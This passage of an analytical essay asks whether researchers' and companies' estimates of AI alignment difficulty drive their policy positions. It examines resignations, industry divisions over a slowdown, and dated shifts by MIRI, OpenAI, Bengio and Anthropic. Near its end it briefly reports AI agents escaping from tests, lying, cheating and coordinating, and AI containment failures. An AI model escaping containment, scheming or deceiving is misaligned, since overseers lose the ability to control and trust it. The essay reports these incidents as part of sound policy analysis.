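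Coxon's resignation on September 8, 2026, is harder to explain by self-interest. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Because he helped build models, his career did not depend on people worrying about them. Even if he wanted attention, he could hardly have counted on getting it when he gave up his job, though his post did receive 104 million views, according to Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026).

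His resignation shows that at least one researcher who built these systems came to find the risk unacceptable despite having a career reason not to. It does not show how hard he thinks alignment is, because someone could write, as he did, that "neither company is acting responsibly" while putting the chance of disaster at only 5%. It also does not show what made him worried. He may have learned something alarming at work, or he may have lost faith in the companies first and become more pessimistic afterward.

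Public resignations are also a biased sample. They include people whose concerns outweighed their interest in staying, but not those who gradually adopted a more comfortable belief and would have had no reason to announce it. Even many resignations therefore could not show that self-interest has little effect on those who stay.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on October 3. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he complained that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

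OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports Robinson's argument that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. One of his examples was the breach of Hugging Face.

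People with very different views of alignment could accept this criticism of how OpenAI works. Someone who thinks alignment is easy might still agree that a careless company can cause a disaster, and someone who expects a single critical try would consider trial and error fatal at that point, however well it had worked before. Robinson's case is therefore weak evidence about what employees believe about alignment, though it counts against the idea that they always defend their employer. It is less surprising than Coxon's because Robinson's job was to report on safety, which gave him a professional reason to want more care.

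Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, called himself "among the longest-tenured employees" there. If so, most of the staff arrived more recently, and hiring alone could have changed the company's typical view.

Departures could do the same. Suppose that half of a company's 100 safety researchers are very worried, and that each year 20% of the worried ones and 5% of the others leave. If nobody replaces them, the worried share will fall from 50% to about 37% in three years. An outsider might conclude that experience had reassured the researchers, even though none had changed their minds.

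### The industry split over a slowdown

A week after Coxon resigned, AI companies were openly divided over whether to slow down together. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from September 16, describes several chief executives' positions.

| Company | Chief executive's position | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei proposed a detailed plan for slowing development, with government regulation and international coordination | One of the leaders, and preparing to sell shares to the public |
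| OpenAI | Sam Altman supported "pacing" development, which he said did not mean stopping | One of the leaders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown | Behind both in AI, with a large advertising business |

Amodei wanted independent evaluators to have offices, badges and laptops inside the leading companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this. He also wanted democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though he acknowledged getting China to cooperate would be hard. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would support international approaches even if they slowed its models' progress. Altman said safety measures had significant costs but pacing would be well worth them.

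Commercial interest could explain this split. If one company is six months ahead of another and both halve their speed, the second will need a year to reach the point where the first is now. A uniform slowdown therefore protects the leaders from trailing companies such as Meta. The leaders may also afford outside evaluators more easily than a small competitor could. But a slowdown would delay the leaders' own products too, and the evaluators might discover something embarrassing.

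Beliefs about AI could explain the split equally well. ABC News describes Zuckerberg's vision of AI's future as more optimistic. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021 and have long presented it as the more safety-minded of the two. People who share a founder's view are more likely to join the company, which could reinforce the difference. Because there are only three companies and the two leading companies are on the same side, nobody can separate the effect of commercial position from the effect of belief.

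The positions are also weak evidence of how hard Altman and Zuckerberg think alignment is. Altman could support pacing because of hacking, and Zuckerberg could think alignment is hard but trust Meta to handle it without its competitors. Estimates from employees of a single company would be more informative. If those who thought alignment was harder were also more likely to want a slowdown, the company's commercial interests could not explain the difference, since all of them work there.

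Another test would be whether the companies' positions change when their ranking does. If Anthropic fell far behind and still wanted a slowdown, or Meta took the lead and still opposed one, commercial interest would be a poor explanation for their positions.

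## Changes of mind as tests of cause and effect

A company's beliefs and commercial interests can support the same position for years, so a position it has always held doesn't show which of them produced it. A change of mind with a known date is more informative. If someone's estimate of how hard alignment is determines their policy position, the estimate should change before the position does, and nothing else should have changed in between that would explain the new position equally well.

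If someone takes a new job or commits to a policy and only later revises their estimate of how hard alignment is, reverse causation is more likely. If their estimate and policy position both change soon after an outside event, that event may have caused both changes. A change in position without a change in the estimate must have another cause. If the estimate changes and the position stays the same or moves in the unexpected direction, the position probably depended on more than the estimate.

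MIRI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have all made enough dated statements to allow this test. It is harder to apply in all four cases because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 shortened many people's timelines, alarmed the public and made AI far more valuable commercially, all within a few months.

### MIRI's turn from research to policy

MIRI spent most of the 2010s on technical research, much of it mathematical. In December 2020, it announced that the research program it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In November 2021, it began publishing long discussions in which Yudkowsky explained why he expected other people's plans to fail too. By April 2022, he was writing that humanity would not solve alignment.

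This pessimism did not immediately lead to a campaign for a halt. In *AGI Ruin*, in June 2022, Yudkowsky argued that people could not simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips were everywhere and knowledge of algorithms kept spreading. Nine months later, in a March 2023 essay for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called on governments to impose an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. MIRI followed in January 2024, announcing that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research.

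Yudkowsky was already close to certain of disaster in June 2022, so he could not have become much more pessimistic by March 2023. The political situation had changed much more by then, as ChatGPT had made advanced AI a common topic of conversation and an open letter calling for a six-month pause had drawn worldwide attention.

Scott Alexander describes a similar shift among safety advocates. He writes that from the beginning of the AI safety community until about 2023, the conventional wisdom was that a global pause had only a slim chance, so people should prepare for a world in which the race continued. Once the public understood what ChatGPT implied, advocates concluded that a pause was more achievable than they had thought and put more effort into it. On his account, they had always preferred a pause but changed their minds about whether they could get one.

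The calculation for deciding whether to attempt a pause shows how this can happen. In the hard case, where building now carries a 95% risk, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 4%. Someone whose estimate of that chance rose from 1% in 2022 to 10% in 2023 because of political news would go from dismissing a campaign to joining it without changing their view of alignment. In the easy case, where building now carries a 2% risk, no chance of success is high enough to justify an attempt, so the same news would not lead someone to join.

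Estimates of difficulty may therefore have determined how people used the opportunity created by rising public concern in 2023. Nora Belrose, who thought a technical failure of alignment was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, used it to argue against a pause. She also feared the authority that would enforce a pause, so her case is weak evidence at best.

Alexander wrote this account three years after the events, in an essay arguing that people should still prepare for a continuing race, and his case is stronger if that view was once conventional. But Yudkowsky's statements from the time fit his account. Alexander adds that newer members of the community don't know that anyone ever took the alternative to a pause seriously. If so, some people who joined after 2023 may have picked up their support for a pause from the movement around them, without first working out how hard alignment is.

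MIRI is also pessimistic about how well people will handle alignment, not only about its technical difficulty. In the 2024 commentary *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outside researcher recalls MIRI's leaders occasionally saying that alignment might be fairly easy and people would still have a very good chance of botching it. The researcher considered this the most underappreciated part of MIRI's position, since competition and poor organization can ruin a project that a calm team would complete.

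Another explanation is self-interest. An organization whose research has failed has a motive to conclude that the problem is extraordinarily hard, rather than that it chose a poor approach, and it also needs something new to do. The dates fit this explanation too, since MIRI admitted the failure in 2020 and published its bleakest statements afterward. However, Yudkowsky had already been warning for many years that alignment was very difficult, so the failure could at most have deepened his pessimism.

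The order of events supports the idea that pessimism contributed to MIRI's demand for a halt. Its leaders had lost hope in their research more than two years before Yudkowsky's TIME essay. But pessimism alone had not been enough, and the change in public opinion better explains the timing.

### OpenAI's retreat from openness and partial return

When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, its founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work, including code, and would share any patents with the world. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then its chief scientist, told The Verge that this approach had been wrong. From these two statements alone, a reader might conclude that he had changed his mind.

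A private email shows that Sutskever already had doubts about openness three weeks after OpenAI's launch. On January 2, 2016, he wrote to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an essay in which Scott Alexander, worried about a very fast takeoff, had questioned OpenAI's openness. Sutskever summarized the danger that, if "a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one", publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he considered sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

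OpenAI published the email in March 2024, during a dispute with Musk. Until then, outsiders would have dated Sutskever's doubts years too late. The email is the clearest case in OpenAI's history of someone connecting openness to the difficulty of alignment. Sutskever focused on how much harder it is to build safe AI than unsafe AI, because that gap gives a reckless developer an advantage. He did not say how likely he thought this was, so the email shows how an estimate could lead to a policy but not that his estimate had changed.

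OpenAI's later decisions mixed safety reasons with others.

| Date | What happened | Safety reason | Other reason or circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Sutskever privately expects OpenAI to become less open | Unsafe AI may be easier to build than safe AI | Openness helps recruitment for now |
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full version of GPT-2 | People might misuse it, for example to mass-produce fake news | OpenAI set up a for-profit arm a month later |
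| March 2023 | OpenAI withholds details of how it built GPT-4 | More powerful models could make serious harm easy | Competitors want to build the same thing |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes the weights of two gpt-oss models | Its tests found that misuse would stay below its threshold for high risk | Chinese open models are popular and competitive |

In 2023, Sutskever said competition was a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety, though he expected this to change as models became more powerful. He probably meant it, since safety would have been the more admirable reason to give. The danger he described was also mostly misuse, which does not depend on how hard alignment is.

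The 2025 release is even harder to explain by a changed view of alignment. In January of that year, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and that not all of his colleagues agreed. OpenAI then delayed the release for extra safety tests, in which it trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The tests could have stopped the release, so safety did affect the decision. But nobody at OpenAI justified the new policy by saying that alignment had turned out to be easier. Sutskever, who had called open-sourcing powerful AI a bad idea, had left the company in May 2024, so staff turnover may explain part of the change.

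These models were also weaker than OpenAI's best. Someone could consistently want to publish them and keep a much more capable system secret, so the release may not have been a full reversal. Even so, OpenAI's openness followed its competitive position more closely than it followed any known estimate of alignment difficulty. Secrecy protected its lead in 2023, and publishing weights helped it compete with free rival models in 2025.

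### Yoshua Bengio's two changes

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, had shown little concern about catastrophe before he publicly changed his mind in 2023. He signed the March letter calling for a six-month pause, and in July he urged the US Senate to regulate AI.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers that Transformer published on October 8, Bengio (2026) writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue. He told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. ChatGPT then convinced him that very capable systems that nobody knew how to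 control were much closer than he had assumed.

This is unusually direct evidence of reverse causation, since a leading scientist reports that his work shaped his estimate for years. But he is recalling this after changing sides, and he is urging others to follow. People who change sides may describe their earlier mistakes as self-deception when they were ordinary ones. In 2015, a reasonable person could have thought such AI was remote without having a motive to think so.

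In 2023, his estimate seems to have changed before his policy position. But by his own account, he had mainly learned that the systems were closer, not that alignment required more work than he had thought. He had expected others to finish that work in time, and a shorter deadline made this less likely. The case is therefore evidence that beliefs about risk can change policy positions, but weaker evidence that beliefs about difficulty can.

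Bengio's second change separates the two more clearly. In 2025, he founded LawZero, a nonprofit to build AI that is safe by design and will not scheme against people. In January 2026, Fortune reported that he had become much more optimistic about a technical solution. He was still optimistic in the October letter, where he writes that he has "never been more confident" of being on a path to AI that stays under human control.

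Bengio's position on governance hardened over the same year. In September, he told AFP that humanity was losing control of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). In the October letter, he asked staff who truly prioritize safety to leave the leading companies. The following week, he and more than 400 other scientists called for an international regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). They wanted companies to disclose AI breaches publicly. They also wanted models that can hack to be disconnected from the internet by default (Kervin, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, 2026).

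Bengio's case shows that believing alignment is easier does not always lead people to favor milder policies. His position is consistent because his confidence is in an approach that is still under development, and he has none in the companies. He writes that neither the United States, nor China, nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. He thinks LawZero and similar groups have a path to doing so but lack time and people.

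Becoming more optimistic about what researchers could do with more time is a reason to favor attempting a pause, because it lowers one's estimate of the risk after a successful pause (r₁) but not of the risk of building now (r₀). In the moderate case, r₀ is 0.30 and the risk after a failed pause is 0.35. If r₁ is 0.25, even a successful pause does little good, and an attempt needs about a 59% chance of success to be worthwhile. If a promising new approach lowers r₁ to 0.10, the required chance drops to about 22%.

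Optimism about the companies' present methods would have the opposite effect. If r₀ were 0.05, with a risk of 0.03 after a successful pause and 0.08 after a failed one, the attempt would need about a 98% chance of success. Surveys that ask whether alignment is solvable, without specifying by whom or how soon, would group these two kinds of optimists together.

Several other things changed for Bengio in 2026. Three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed the summer's incidents of AI agents escaping from tests. Bengio wanted to understand the causes before deciding what to do, and within four weeks he was asking staff to leave. The incidents probably affected his view of the companies more than his view of LawZero's approach, which would raise r₀ and leave r₁ unchanged.

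He had also lost faith in the alternatives. The October letter says that sufficient government regulation is not on track to arrive in time, which makes individual decisions by staff more important. Bengio argues that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable, a moral rule that makes the exact estimate of difficulty almost irrelevant.

Finally, LawZero would benefit if people followed Bengio's advice. Canada and Germany had just committed CAN$300 million to it, and the letter presents a shortage of people as one of its main constraints. Bengio therefore has an interest in believing that LawZero's approach is promising and that the companies are unsafe. This does not show that he is wrong on either point, but he says his career once distorted his judgment, and building LawZero could do so again.

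### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic has come closest to promising in advance that an estimate of alignment's difficulty would determine its policy. In March 2023, it promised to sound the alarm in a pessimistic scenario. It wrote in the same document that it should always act as if it might be in such a scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

But the promise has a weakness as a test, because Anthropic thought its research needed the most capable models in every scenario, even the pessimistic one, where it would use them to prove the danger to others. The estimate could therefore change a great deal without changing whether Anthropic built advanced AI, which is the decision its critics care about most.

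In September 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy of the kind Karnofsky supported, which gave it a more concrete condition for pausing. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, described the policy to the US Senate on December 6. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, wrote that it implicitly required Anthropic to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The company could meanwhile use its best permitted model to develop the missing protections, and its wish to resume training would give it a reason to finish them.

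This trigger does not require anyone to decide which difficulty scenario is true. A company could think alignment is easy and still have to stop because its security was inadequate, or think it very hard and continue because it had completed every required step. That makes the commitment easier for outsiders to check, but it weakens the connection between belief and policy that the March document described. Kaplan told the senators that creating safe AI might be easy, but that it was crucial to prepare for less optimistic scenarios. He did not repeat the warning that alignment might be essentially unsolvable, although the forum's title included "doomsday scenarios".

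Kaplan's statement included a technical judgment that later developments could have changed. He thought the most promising approach might be to train systems on the steps of a task instead of its final outcome, which could produce safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. The long-task reinforcement learning that worries Evan Hubinger largely rewards outcomes, so as companies came to rely on it, anyone who had counted on Kaplan's approach should have raised their estimate of how difficult alignment is. But Anthropic had not published a numerical estimate in 2023, so outsiders cannot tell whether its leaders raised theirs.

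In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and dropped the commitment to stop regardless of what its competitors did. Kaplan told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while rivals kept going. Anthropic also pointed to slow government action and to safety requirements that a single company could hardly meet. None of these reasons was that alignment looked easier. The timing would fit that explanation, though, because Jan Leike had written a month earlier that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever before.

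Seven months later, the company's position shifted toward restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that companies must increase the capabilities of their models more slowly. The first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He wanted a slower pace so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

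That reason is about timelines. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work, even if the amount of work stays the same. Neither the February explanation nor the reason Amodei put first in September was that alignment had proved harder than Anthropic expected.

The two changes are consistent if Anthropic's leaders believe that stopping alone is futile but that a joint slowdown would be useful. Both changes also fit the company's commercial interests. In February Anthropic kept its freedom to compete, and by September it was ahead and would benefit if everyone slowed down at once. Karpf notes that the company had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

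However, a commercial motive is a poor explanation for the underlying concern. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. Amodei, for example, joined the field in 2014 and was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

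This counts against the claim that owning an AI company produced Amodei's concern, but it cannot show what produced the policy. He held roughly the same concern while he favored building quickly and carefully, while his company promised to stop under certain conditions, and while he called for a slower pace, so the concern alone cannot explain why the policy changed.

### How the cases compare

Bengio appears twice in the table because his two changes give different results.

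| Case | Order of change | Main rival explanation | Strength of the evidence that difficulty drove policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2020–2024 | Loss of hope in research, then a call for a halt, then new priorities | Public concern made a halt look achievable | Moderate. Pessimism probably mattered but does not explain the timing |
| OpenAI, 2015–2025 | Private doubts about openness, then secrecy, then a partial return | Competition, funding and changes of staff | Weak. Only the 2016 email links openness to difficulty |
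| Bengio, 2022–2023 | Alarm about AI's progress, then support for a pause and regulation | Shorter timelines | Moderate for a link between risk and policy, weak for difficulty |
| Bengio, 2026 | Optimism about a solution, then a harder line on companies | Recent incidents, distrust of companies, LawZero's needs | Evidence against the simple version, in which optimism softens policy |
| Anthropic, 2023–2026 | No published estimate, but two changes of policy in 2026 | Rivals, faster AI progress and commercial position | Very weak. The reasons it emphasized were not about difficulty |

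No one in these cases announced a revised estimate of alignment difficulty, with everything else roughly unchanged, and then adopted a new policy because of it. MIRI comes closest. Most of the other cases involve changes in timelines or feasibility, either of which can change a policy even if the estimate of difficulty stays the same.

### What public dates can miss

People often hold a belief long before they state it, as Sutskever's email shows. The delay would matter little if it were always the same length, but someone might announce a policy at once and explain the reasons a year later.

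Suppose a person's estimate changes six months before their policy, and they announce each change after a separate delay that is equally likely to be any length from zero to two years. They will then announce the changes in the wrong order about 28% of the time. If their policy changed six months before their estimate instead, they would still announce the estimate first about 28% of the time. Seeing the estimate announced first is therefore useful evidence but far from proof that it changed first. It should move someone who thought the two cases equally likely to about 72% confidence.

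Longer gaps between announcements are better evidence of the order in which beliefs changed. Under these assumptions, delays alone could make an estimate that came second appear to come first by at most 18 months. MIRI's leaders gave up on their research program 27 months before Yudkowsky called for a shutdown, so slow announcements are a poor explanation for that order. Only a few months separated ChatGPT's release from Bengio's signature on the pause letter, so the evidence for the order in which his private beliefs changed in 2023 is largely his own memory.

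Some changes of mind never become public. Dai complains that some people have changed their minds about pausing AI without acknowledging that they were wrong before. Their reasons may differ from those of people who explain themselves, because someone who followed friends or an employer has less to say publicly than someone persuaded by a technical result. Public accounts may therefore make evidence look more influential than it is.

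These histories also leave out people who changed their estimates of how hard alignment is but kept their policy positions. A researcher who decided that alignment was twice as hard as they had thought, but still supported the same rules, would seldom make the news. Counting only dramatic changes of position therefore exaggerates how often a new estimate leads to a new position.

An individual's change of mind is a better test than an organization's because an organization's membership also changes, as OpenAI's did when Sutskever left. The test is better still if the person recorded numbers in advance, as Hubinger did in 2024 with percentages that he revised in 2025.
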